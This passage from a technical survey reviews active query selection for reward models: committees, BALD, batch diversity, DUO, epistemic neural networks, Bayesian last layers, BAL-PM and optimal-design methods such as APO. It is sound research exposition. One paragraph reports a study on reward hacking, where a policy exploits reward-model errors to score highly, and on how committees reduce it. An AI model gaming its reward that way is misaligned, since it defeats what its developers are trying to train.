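The results were clearer in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal square and, in the harder version, also avoid a square of lava. In the easy version, 17% of clips from random behaviour reached the goal, and BALD gave no advantage, but this was only one run. With the lava, about 95% of clips earned no reward, 4% ended badly and only 1% reached the goal. BALD and standard deviation solved this version with fewer labels than random selection, averaged over three runs. As with Lewis and Gale's headlines, uncertainty-based selection helped when informative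 examples were rare but still present in the pool.

The variation ratio did much worse than standard deviation on this task, which surprised Clarke. A likely reason is that it keeps selecting ties, which make up about 90% of random pairs in this grid world because both clips earn nothing. With two possible answers, the variation ratio ranks pairs as predictive entropy does, by how close $\bar p$ is to 0.5, and $\bar p$ stays at 0.5 even after the committee has learned that two clips are equally good. Standard deviation falls to zero once the members agree on the tie. This explanation is tentative because there were only three runs.

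Clarke's results suggest that committees help on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If a task takes few labels, labelling ends before the committee becomes useful, and if the agent almost never produces informative behaviour, the pool contains nothing worth selecting. His tasks were far simpler than Atari, and he is uncertain whether the findings carry over to more complicated ones.

### Why batches need diversity

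Labellers usually receive queries in batches, because retraining a committee after every answer takes time. The standard method scores each query separately and sends those with the highest scores. These queries often score high for the same reason, so the first few labels resolve the uncertainty they share and the rest add little.

Suppose four reward models are each certain about three queries, where 1 means that the first output wins:

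| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each query has a mutual information of 1 bit, so the acquisition function ranks them equally. But the label for A determines the label for B, so labelling both yields only 1 bit in total. Labelling A and C yields 2 bits and identifies the correct model. In a real committee, the members might disagree about whether people like bullet points, and A and B might both compare an answer with bullet points to one without, on different topics.

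Random selection can beat a carefully designed rule partly because it doesn't concentrate on one question like this. Clarke cites an experiment by Kirsch and colleagues in which BALD chose images of handwritten characters in batches of five and did worse than random selection because it undersampled several kinds of character. In Clarke's own CartPole experiment, BALD needed fewer labels when it chose queries one at a time than when it chose ten at once, although he ran the one-at-a-time version only six times. He found the same effect in the grid world. Christiano and colleagues used a first batch of 500 comparisons on Atari, so overlapping queries may have contributed to their mixed results.

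Lewis and Gale had already guarded against duplicates by choosing half of each batch from predictions just above 50% and half from just below. Identical headlines get identical scores, so they would normally fill at most half the batch. This doesn't carry over to comparisons, where swapping the two outputs turns a prediction of 45% into 55%, so the same pair could appear in both halves.

Choosing queries one at a time avoids collecting overlapping information if labels arrive quickly and retraining takes little compute. Clarke retrained the reward models after each label but did not update the agent until the batch was complete. This would be much harder with people writing judgements over days and a reward model the size of a language model. Kirsch and colleagues' BatchBALD instead scores a whole batch together, so it counts overlapping information only once. Clarke suggested it as future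 work.

### Queries that don't help the current policy

Even a varied batch of queries can teach the reward model things that don't immediately help the policy, because a query can be informative about the reward function as a whole but concern situations that the current policy never reaches. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this explains why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random selection in simulated control.

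The problem arises in methods that store an agent's past behaviour and reuse it for training. One widely used example is PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which can draw queries from anywhere in its store, including behaviour the agent has since abandoned. Much of the later research, including Hu and colleagues' experiments, builds on B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark that provides a standard version of PEBBLE. B-Pref also provides simulated human teachers, some of which are designed to make mistakes.

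Hu and colleagues first illustrated the problem with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal in the opposite corner and received only eight labels. Random selection and selection by committee disagreement both tended to pick movements that the current policy was unlikely to make. An agent whose queries came only from its recent movements learned faster.

Their remedy, policy-aligned query selection, is a small change to PEBBLE. It picks pairs at random from the latest 10 stretches of behaviour on most tasks, instead of from a store of 100, and needs only one reward model. On three simulated walking and running tasks, changing only the query selection made the queries more typical of the current policy and clearly improved performance.

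An error bound gives the intuition. Let $Q$ be the true long-run value of the current policy's actions and $\hat Q$ the value that training estimates. Hu and colleagues show that

$$\lVert Q-\hat Q\rVert_{\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the reward model's average error, and $\alpha$ is the average error in estimating long-run value from the learned reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to an error of 1 in estimated value. These averages cover only the situations and actions the current policy produces, so the bound doesn't include the reward model's errors elsewhere.

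The bound concerns how accurately training estimates the value of the current behaviour. It doesn't show that local queries are enough to find better behaviour that the policy has never tried. Hu and colleagues tested wider searching by drawing 20% or 50% of queries from the whole store, and performance fell. Because the store contains only what the agent has already done, the test doesn't rule out a benefit from queries about new kinds of behaviour.

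The full method also trains the agent more often on recent behaviour and cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips. On a walking task, it scored 672 with 60 labels, compared with 571 for PEBBLE with 150 labels and 949 for training on the true reward. The advantage was smaller on other tasks. On a running task with a four-legged robot and 1,000 labels, it scored 496 and PEBBLE scored 410, with standard deviations above 110 over five runs. On opening a drawer, its success rate was 65% and PEBBLE's was 58%, with standard deviations above 40 percentage points. These comparisons measure query selection together with the other two changes, so they overstate what query selection achieved.

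Misalignment can't easily explain the mixed results of Christiano and colleagues, because they used on-policy training methods, and Hu and colleagues point out that such methods don't have this problem.

### Combining relevance, uncertainty and diversity

If the store of recent behaviour is very small, its clips resemble each other, which Hu and colleagues suggest makes queries less informative. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed *DUO* to keep queries relevant to the policy without relying on recency alone. Its name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, and it applies a filter for each property.

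The on-policy filter scores each stored stretch of behaviour $\tau$ by how likely the current policy $\pi$ would be to take the same actions $a_t$ in the same situations $s_t$:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Behaviour that scores below average is never selected. Above the average, the chance of selection rises with the score. Old behaviour can therefore still be used in queries if the current policy would probably repeat it.

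DUO then pairs random clips from the selected behaviour and passes each pair to a committee of three reward models. It drops a pair if all three favour the same clip, even if their confidence differs, as with predictions of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction, which is 0.8 for predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Feng and colleagues chose the gap because variance and mutual information may need a large committee to be accurate. However, the gap ignores the middle prediction, and one badly trained model can make it large.

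To select diverse pairs, DUO represents each pair of clips as a list of the differences between their predicted rewards at each moment. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists, and the labeller sees only the pair closest to the centre of each group. The number of groups depends on the data, so a repetitive batch produces fewer queries and leaves more of the labelling budget for later in training.

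Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and labels from a program. It beat PEBBLE and four of its successors on most of them. Hu and colleagues' method, which picks recent pairs at random, did slightly better on one running task. On opening a door, all the methods ended at a similar level, but DUO needed only about 2,760 labels, while the others used nearly their whole budget. (The paper's text gives that budget as 5,000 and its figure as 4,000.)

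Some of the gain probably came from timing. Because DUO sends fewer queries per batch, its labeling continues later into training, when the agent behaves differently. Feng and colleagues tested this on a walking task with a four-legged robot by extending the other methods' labeling schedules to match DUO's. The other methods all improved, but DUO still performed best. Removing any of DUO's three filters also reduced performance, so the gain doesn't depend on committee disagreement alone.

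Most of the labels came from programs that never made mistakes, so it is hard to judge how well these methods handle aleatoric uncertainty. Feng and colleagues note that predictive entropy and committee disagreement perform similarly with such labels, but they expect entropy to do worse with people, because it favours pairs that are hard to judge. They also tested five kinds of faulty teacher, and DUO beat nearly all the other methods with most of them. It did slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' method with a teacher that sometimes gave the wrong answer at random.

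There is little evidence from human labelers. Hu and colleagues provided 100 labels themselves on one running task, where their method beat PEBBLE. Feng and colleagues had one person who already knew the task teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg, using 150 labels for each method. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand.

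Feng and colleagues tested DUO only on control tasks and left language models to future work. Applying DUO to language models would first require changing its diversity filter. A robot clip has a predicted reward at every moment, so two queries can differ in many ways. A standard language reward model gives a whole answer one score, which reduces each query to a single number, the difference between its two answers' scores. The filter could not distinguish a pair of poems from a pair of tax explanations with the same difference.

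## Measuring what a language reward model does not know

Committees for games and simulated robots usually consist of small networks that start from different random weights. The members of a committee of language reward models usually all start from the same pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether such a committee still helps choose queries. None of their selection rules significantly beat random selection.

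### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving used the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, so every pair already had a human label. Each committee member began as a copy of one language model with 417 million parameters. They replaced its last layer with a random one that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member trained on a different half of the data.

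A program drew 16 comparisons at random from the 92,858 in the training set, revealed the label of the one with the highest score, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared random selection with uncertainty sampling, committee variance and Thompson sampling, which picks one committee member at random and takes the candidate that member rewards most highly.

Over five training runs, no rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and in tests on summaries of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

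The experiment had little room to show a gain. Even when trained on the full dataset, which had about 23 times as many labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 62% (±3 points) of Reddit comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. With such a narrow range between the two, five runs could easily miss a modest saving in labels. Gleave and Irving also note that a fixed dataset may understate the benefit of selection, because newly generated pairs of summaries might be more informative than any in the dataset.

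### Comparing disagreement with actual error

A single human label can't show how wrong a predicted probability is. If a reward model predicts 70% and the labeller picks the other summary, the prediction may still be right. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a separate reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The test with this "oracle" had four steps:

1. The oracle gives each pair a probability that a person would prefer the first summary.
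2. A program draws labels at random from those probabilities, and the committee trains on some of the pairs with these labels.
3. For each pair, the KL divergence between the committee's prediction and the oracle's gives the committee's error.
4. The Spearman correlation compares the ranking of pairs by error with their ranking by committee variance. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

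The correlation ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42 members. Training the members on different halves of the data made no significant difference.

A correlation of 0.36 is weak but still somewhat useful. If error and disagreement both followed normal distributions, the pair with the most disagreement out of 16 random pairs would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average. Choosing the pair with a perfect measure of error would raise this to about 1.8.

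Even an ideal measure of epistemic uncertainty would have a correlation below 1 with the model's errors, because it gives the typical size of the errors on a certain kind of pair, and the prediction for any one pair may happen to be right. Gleave and Irving did not estimate the highest possible correlation, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the committee.

### Explanations for the failure

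Gleave and Irving suspect that the committee's members were too alike. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained starting point, but this also keeps the members close to each other. If the pretrained model represents two summaries almost identically, every member will probably give them similar scores, even if people strongly prefer one. They offer this as speculation and did not test it by training a committee from several pretrained models.

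Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made a similar comparison for another purpose: to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Committees of models from separate pretraining runs generalized better than committees of models that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. This supports the suspicion that shared pretraining limits a committee.

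But Eisenstein and colleagues found that some kinds of reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because all the committee members made similar errors, which disagreement can't reveal. Separate pretraining also repeats a very expensive stage. The study did not test whether the more varied committees choose better queries.

Gleave and Irving also consider whether label noise, which varies greatly between pairs, outweighs epistemic uncertainty. This could explain why uncertainty sampling failed, but it explains less well why variance failed, because variance is less sensitive to noise.

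The formula that uses uncertainty to choose queries could also be at fault. Gleave and Irving think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Christiano and colleagues had succeeded when they used variance to choose queries. But that success was inconsistent, so it is only weak evidence for their view.

Finally, the pairs might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than choosing pairs at random. To test this, Gleave and Irving suggest repeatedly choosing whichever label most improves accuracy on held-out data, to estimate the best possible result.

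### Small heads and epistemic neural networks

Because the correlation rose with committee size, Gleave and Irving thought thousands of members might be enough. Fine-tuning thousands of language models is impractical, so later researchers made the members much smaller.

The backbone, a language model without its output layer, turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A small network called a head turns the embedding into a reward. If the backbone stays frozen, a team can compute each embedding once, store it, and train many heads on the stored embeddings with little compute.

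In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained ten such heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google model. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units. Together the heads form a simple epistemic neural network (ENN), which takes an extra input $z$ called the epistemic index. Here $z$ is an integer from 1 to 10 that selects a head, and the reward becomes $r(x,y \mid z)$. The spread of rewards across values of $z$ represents epistemic uncertainty.

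Heads that train on the same labels may all end up giving the same rewards, even for unfamiliar answers. To prevent this, the loss includes a penalty:

$$L_{\mathrm{ENN}}(\theta) = \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert_2 + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta \mid z)\big]$$

Here $L(\theta \mid z)$ is the usual preference loss for one head, and $\tilde\theta$ is that head's random initial weights. The penalty pulls each head back towards its own initial weights. The labels outweigh this pull for familiar kinds of answer, but the heads continue to differ on unfamiliar ones.

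Asghari and colleagues built a larger ENN on a model with nine billion parameters. Each of its 100 heads adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. Where there are labels, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one. Elsewhere, the fixed networks keep the heads' outputs different. Setting $z$ to 0 selects a separate head, which supplies the main reward estimate. Only that head's training changes the backbone. They estimate that the ENN adds well under 5% to the number of parameters.

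Two of their examples come from this ENN before it had seen any labels. The prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Of the pairs available, the heads disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral", and least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The heads were still random, so their disagreement reflected only how differently the backbone represented the two answers. That disagreement is enough to avoid paying for comparisons between near-duplicates, but it contains no information about what people prefer.

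### Checking an ENN with several labels at once

A loss that scores one label at a time can't show whether an ENN's uncertainty estimates are good. Suppose that, for the question about descaling a kettle, every head in one ENN gives citric acid a 50% chance of winning, while in another ENN half the heads give it 10% and half give it 90%. Both ENNs predict 50% for a single label, so they get the same loss.

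The two ENNs give different probabilities for two labels from different people. The chance that both people choose citric acid is 25% under the first ENN and 41% under the second, which is the average of 1% and 81%. The second ENN will usually have the lower loss on several labels taken together if nine in ten people prefer citric acid, but the first will do better on average if people are evenly divided.

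Dwaracherla and colleagues used a loss of this kind, dyadic joint negative log-loss, which tests predictions for groups of labels drawn from two queries. They trained an ENN and an ordinary reward model on 40,000 comparisons. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. The ENN and the ordinary model had similar losses on single labels, but the ENN did much better on the joint loss.

They describe this as a sanity check. It shows that the differences between heads contain useful information, but not whether the heads disagree most on the pairs where the reward model is most wrong, which Gleave and Irving had measured.

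### Bayesian last layers

A single head can also give an uncertainty estimate if it is linear, so that the reward is $r(x,y) = \theta^\top h$, where $h$ is the embedding. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, sets out the calculation. It starts from a normal distribution over the possible weights $\theta$, finds the most probable weights given the labels, and then computes

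$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} (h_w-h_l)(h_w-h_l)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{h^\top H^{-1} h}$$

The matrix $H$ records the directions in which the embeddings of labelled pairs have differed, and $u$ is the uncertainty about one answer's reward.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for length and one for warmth. A team has labelled 99 pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair differ by one unit in length but are equally warm. With $\lambda = 1$, $H$ has diagonal entries of 100 for length and 1 for warmth. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for an answer with embedding $(1,0)$ and 1 for an answer with embedding $(0,1)$. Labelling pairs that differ in warmth would reduce the second uncertainty.

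The full formula gives each labelled pair a weight that is greatest when the two rewards are close. These weights change whenever $\theta$ changes, so a program would have to recompute the whole sum after every round of labelling. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the weights, so $u$ depends on which pairs people have judged but not on which answer they preferred.

This takes little compute. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, $H$ has about 17 million entries, far fewer than the language model has parameters. But the calculation depends entirely on the frozen embedding. If the backbone maps a sincere apology and a sarcastic one to the same embedding, $u$ will be the same for both, and the head can't learn to score them differently, however many labels it is trained on.

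### BAL-PM and varied prompts

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) also used the Reddit comparisons, with a committee of small heads on a frozen seven-billion-parameter model. They chose 320 queries at a time from a pool of about 92,000. BALD, which selects by mutual information, again did no better than random selection.

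Repetition was part of the problem. The pool contained only about 14,000 different prompts, so each came with six or seven comparisons on average. In a typical BALD batch, the number of different prompts was only about 70% of the number of queries. Their method, Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), adds a term that favours prompts unlike those already labelled. Each query's score is

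$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

Here $U$ is the mutual information from the heads. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count $n(x)$ is the number of labelled prompts within half of $D(x)$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With $d = 1$, the value Melo and colleagues used, the first labelled neighbour lowers the term in brackets by 1, the second by a half and the third by a third. Together, these terms estimate how much a query would add to the entropy, or spread, of the labelled prompts.

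After each choice, the program updates the counts for nearby prompts and chooses again, which spreads a batch across different subjects. It retrains the heads from scratch only when the 320 labels arrive.

Melo and colleagues ran each experiment on one high-end graphics processor in about a day. Computing the embeddings beforehand took a few hours with the 7-billion-parameter model and about four days with the 70- and 140-billion-parameter models.

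BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict Reddit comparisons equally well, and 68% fewer for news articles. On Reddit, BAL-PM's saving was about the same with the larger backbones, and BALD still gave no benefit. The news result comes from a test set of only 2,284 comparisons.

These results suggest that the Reddit pairs are not all equally informative. Melo and colleagues also found that BAL-PM did worse when they removed either of its two terms, so disagreement between the heads did help. Replacing mutual information with predictive entropy made BAL-PM much worse, which is consistent with the explanation that noisy labels mislead uncertainty sampling.

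Repetition is a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's result. Their program chose each query from 16 random candidates, rather than from the whole pool as BALD did in the later study, so it could not easily fill a batch with the same few prompts.

The savings may also be smaller elsewhere. Random selection often repeated prompts in this pool, but a project that uses each prompt only once has no repetition to avoid. Melo and colleagues also used a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons to choose settings and decide when to stop training. That is more than the roughly 24,000 labels collected in each run, and a team starting a new task would have to pay for such labels too. BAL-PM can also favour nonsensical prompts if their embeddings are widely scattered. Melo and colleagues measured how well the heads predict preferences but did not train a policy on the rewards.

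### Comparing methods on newer reward models

*RewardUQ* tested four methods on the Qwen 3 language models. One uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its layers. Another uses the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy.

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | Differences between heads on a frozen backbone | 32 billion parameters |
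| LoRA committee | Differences between sets of added matrices | 4 billion |
| Dropout with DPO | Repeated predictions with random parts of the embedding switched off | 4 billion |
| Bayesian last layer | The matrix $H$ for one linear head | 32 billion |

The LoRA and dropout methods were tested only on models of up to four billion parameters because these methods need more computing power. The comparison gives each reward an interval of $r \pm \beta u$ and counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap.

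Such intervals can mislead because the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the overall level of the rewards. If one head gives two answers rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11, the intervals are wide even though both heads predict the same preference. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, and notes that researchers often overlook this step.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The starting model mattered more than the choice between methods. Both frozen-backbone methods improved considerably when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, the LoRA and dropout methods did better. A team that needs uncertainty estimates because it has few labels may not have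 a reward model already trained on that much preference data for its task.

The ranking is also only indirect evidence about choosing queries. If $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the numbers of confident ones among them, the main score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

A reward model with 100 right predictions and 10 wrong ones scores 0.33 if 40 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones are confident. It scores 0.65 if every prediction is confident, although its confidence then does not help identify the errors. The score therefore partly rewards accuracy. *RewardUQ* also checks calibration, but it does not test whether any of the methods reduces the number of labels needed.

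### Calibration and error in recent studies

A reward model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations, uses the gap between two answers' scores to measure confidence. With a scaling formula fitted to half of a benchmark, confidence and accuracy on the other half differed by an average of 2.76 percentage points.

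Good calibration doesn't identify the queries worth labelling, because it doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the average predictions of Gleave and Irving's committee were well calibrated, but the committee's disagreement was a poor guide to its errors.

Calibration can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate at each step of a solution how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Before correction, these models consistently overestimated the chance of success. The errors were larger for solutions written by weaker language models and for harder problems, such as those from the AIME mathematics competition. Extra training on calibration brought the average error close to zero. Preference reward models may have the same weakness, so the results of a calibration check on one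 policy's outputs may not hold for the next policy.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested whether reward models' uncertainty reflects noise added to the training labels. Its own model gave higher uncertainty where there was more noise, but the comparison committees did this poorly. That is not necessarily a fault when committees are used to choose queries, because this uncertainty is aleatoric.

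A more practical test is whether uncertainty leads to better training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) used an ENN with small heads to choose pairs of answers from 30 language models, and a large language model supplied the labels. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised a reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The paper treats differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as insignificant, and this one is 0.019. Random pairs from 30 models are already varied, which may leave little for the uncertainty estimates to add.

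## Optimal design: choosing comparisons with statistical guarantees

There are proofs of how many noisy human labels a simpler kind of reward model needs, but none of the committees or small heads described so far comes with one. The proofs draw on optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing the measurements that reveal most about an unknown quantity.

The simpler model is linear, like the Bayesian last layer. Each output has a fixed embedding $\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers, called its features, and its reward is $\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, so the labels are used only to estimate the weights $\theta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first output wins a comparison with probability $p=\sigma(\theta^\top z)$, where $z = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference between the two outputs' features.

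### How much one comparison reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine unknown weights. For a single comparison it is

$$I = p(1-p)\,zz^\top$$

The outer product $zz^\top$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that shows which weights the comparison helps to estimate. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.018 when they differ by 4. A comparison between outputs with equal rewards therefore gives about as much information as 14 comparisons with a reward gap of 4, if the feature differences are the same.

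Suppose one answer is longer, the other is warmer in tone, and people split evenly between them. Then the extra length and the extra warmth are worth about the same. If 98% choose the warmer answer, the extra warmth is worth more, but a few labels can't show how much more, because they would look the same if the true share were 99%.

In the kettle example, a hundred more labels left the 50% prediction for that pair unchanged, but they still made the estimated weights more precise, which improves predictions for other pairs. A tie helps only if the outputs differ in ways that cancel out. Two outputs with the same embedding have $z=0$, so comparing them gives no information about $\theta$.

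### D-optimal and G-optimal design

The information from several comparisons adds up to $H=\sum p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The Bayesian last layer uses the same matrix without the weights $p(1-p)$. The uncertainty about a new pair's reward gap is roughly $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$.

D-optimal design chooses comparisons that maximize the determinant of $H$, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimizes the largest value of $z^\top H^{-1}z$ in the pool, so that no pair's reward gap stays very uncertain. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that both criteria give the same ideal division of labels when every comparison has the same weight.

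Suppose past labels give $H$ diagonal entries of 9 for length and 1 for warmth. If we ignore the weights $p(1-p)$ for the new pair, its score is $z^\top H^{-1}z$.

| Feature difference of the new pair | Score | Determinant of $H$ after labelling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.11 | 10 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 18 |
| (1, 1) | 1.11 | 19 |

Labelling a pair multiplies the determinant by one plus the pair's score, so the highest-scoring pair is also the best single choice for D-optimal design. The pair that differs only in length scores low because the team already knows a lot about length.

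Restoring the weights can change how the pairs rank. If the pair (1, 1) has a reward gap of 4 and the pair (0, 1) is a tie, their weighted scores are 0.02 and 0.25, so the tie is the better choice. But the weights depend on the rewards the team is trying to learn. The team can estimate the weights and update the estimates as labels arrive, or drop the weights, which lets it choose every query before labeling starts.

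The score also grows with the square of the feature difference. A pair with a difference of (2, 2) would score 4.44. The rule therefore favours outputs with extreme embeddings, even if the comparison makes little sense to a person.

Design methods can account for overlap within a batch. Once the pair (1, 1) is in the batch, an identical pair's score falls from 1.11 to 0.53. Finding the best batch is harder because a pool of 1,000 pairs contains about $10^{23}$ batches of ten. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) treats reward modelling as Bradley-Terry regression on embeddings, which connects it to classical design, and approximates the search for the best batch. It compares eight scoring methods on two datasets, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

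### Choosing the prompt and both answers

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use this score to choose prompts as well as answers. Their method, APO, starts with a fixed set of prompts and possible answers, and repeats three steps:

1. It fits $\theta$ to the labels so far and recomputes $H$ with the estimated weights, plus a small constant on the diagonal.
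2. For each prompt, it finds the two answers with the most uncertain reward gap.
3. It sends the labeller the prompt whose pair is the most uncertain of all.

The final policy averages the estimates of $\theta$ from every round and gives the answer with the highest predicted reward. Das and colleagues judge it by its suboptimality gap, which is the true reward it loses, compared with the best answer, on the prompt where it does worst. With $T$ labels, they prove that this gap is at most of the order of

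$$d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for the size of $\theta$. Halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest value that $1/(p(1-p))$ can take. It is 57 if reward gaps reach 4, and about 22,000 if they reach 10.

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. Their example has far more prompts than labels, such as 10,000 prompts and 100 labels. Each prompt has two answers, and the first is better by 9.2 points. The feature difference between the answers is $(1,0)$ for every prompt except one odd prompt, where it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. With at least 98% probability, random selection misses the odd prompt and every label favours the first answer. The best-fitting weights are then nonzero only for the first feature, so the policy chooses the wrong answer on the odd prompt and loses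 9.2 points.

APO would label the odd prompt first or second, because one label on an ordinary prompt leaves the odd one with the highest uncertainty. However, the proof shows only that random selection can fail, and the failure looks serious because the measure is the loss on the worst prompt alone. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001 points. APO's guarantee is also too weak to be useful here, because gaps of 9.2 make $\kappa$ at least 10,000, which puts the bound for 100 labels far above 9.2.

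In their experiments, Das and colleagues dropped the weights $p(1-p)$ to save computation. They also selected whole batches by score without updating $H$ after each choice, so near-duplicates could enter the same batch. They compared the method only with random selection.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews from a pool of 5,000 comparisons, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. The reward model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the pool chosen by APO than on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained on 10% of the pool won 60% of head-to-head comparisons against one trained on the random 40%.

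The second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 2,000 labels, APO's policy again won 60% of the time, according to another reward model. Das and colleagues built this pool so that more than half of its pairs were close, because they expected random selection to do badly there. Under the Bradley-Terry model, close pairs are the most informative, so it is unclear why they should hurt random selection. The result may not carry over to an ordinary pool.

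### Choosing one answer and drawing the other at random

*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the choice by scoring single answers instead of pairs. An answer's Borda score is its chance of beating an answer drawn at random for the same prompt. The paper's method, AE-Borda, keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each Borda score. It chooses the prompt where the best possible score is most uncertain, and then the answer with the highest upper estimate. Like Thompson sampling, this directs labels towards answers that might be the best. The labeller compares the chosen answer with a random one, so each label directly measures the chosen answer's Borda score.

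The suboptimality gap again shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, apart from factors that depend on how complex the reward function is. The reward doesn't have to be linear, but the proof requires both the reward and the Borda score to be smooth functions of the same kind. Das and colleagues object that this assumption is generally false under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, because the Borda score passes rewards through the logistic function. They also argue that random opponents waste labels, because people will nearly always prefer the carefully chosen answer.

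Mehta and colleagues recognize that comparing a language model's answer with a random string of words would be useless, so in their language model version they take the second answer from the fine-tuned starting policy. They also estimate uncertainty with dropout and train the policy with DPO, but the proof doesn't cover any of these changes.

Mehta and colleagues compared this version with DPO on randomly chosen prompts, using three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included general assistance, replies to Reddit posts, haiku and quiz questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results. They report gains of over 13% relative to the baselines, mostly late in training, but call the results somewhat noisy because they could not do many repeated runs.

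On the quiz questions, the model was supposed to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. It did so more often when trained with active selection than with random selection, but it rarely abstained with either.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A deployed system can't always choose its prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) study a system that receives prompts one at a time and decides for each one whether to request a label. Their method, APPO, requests a label only if the uncertainty $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$, with the weights left out of $H$. In the example with length and warmth, with a threshold of 0.5, APPO would request a label for the pair (0, 1), whose uncertainty is 1, and skip the pair (1, 0), whose uncertainty is 0.33.

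Each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction of $z$, so the system can ask only roughly $d/\Gamma^2$ questions before every pair's uncertainty falls below the threshold. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and any worse answer to the same prompt. Ji and colleagues prove that, with a suitable threshold, the number of labels is at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ and the total reward lost at most on the order of $d^2/\Delta$. Neither bound grows with the number of prompts.

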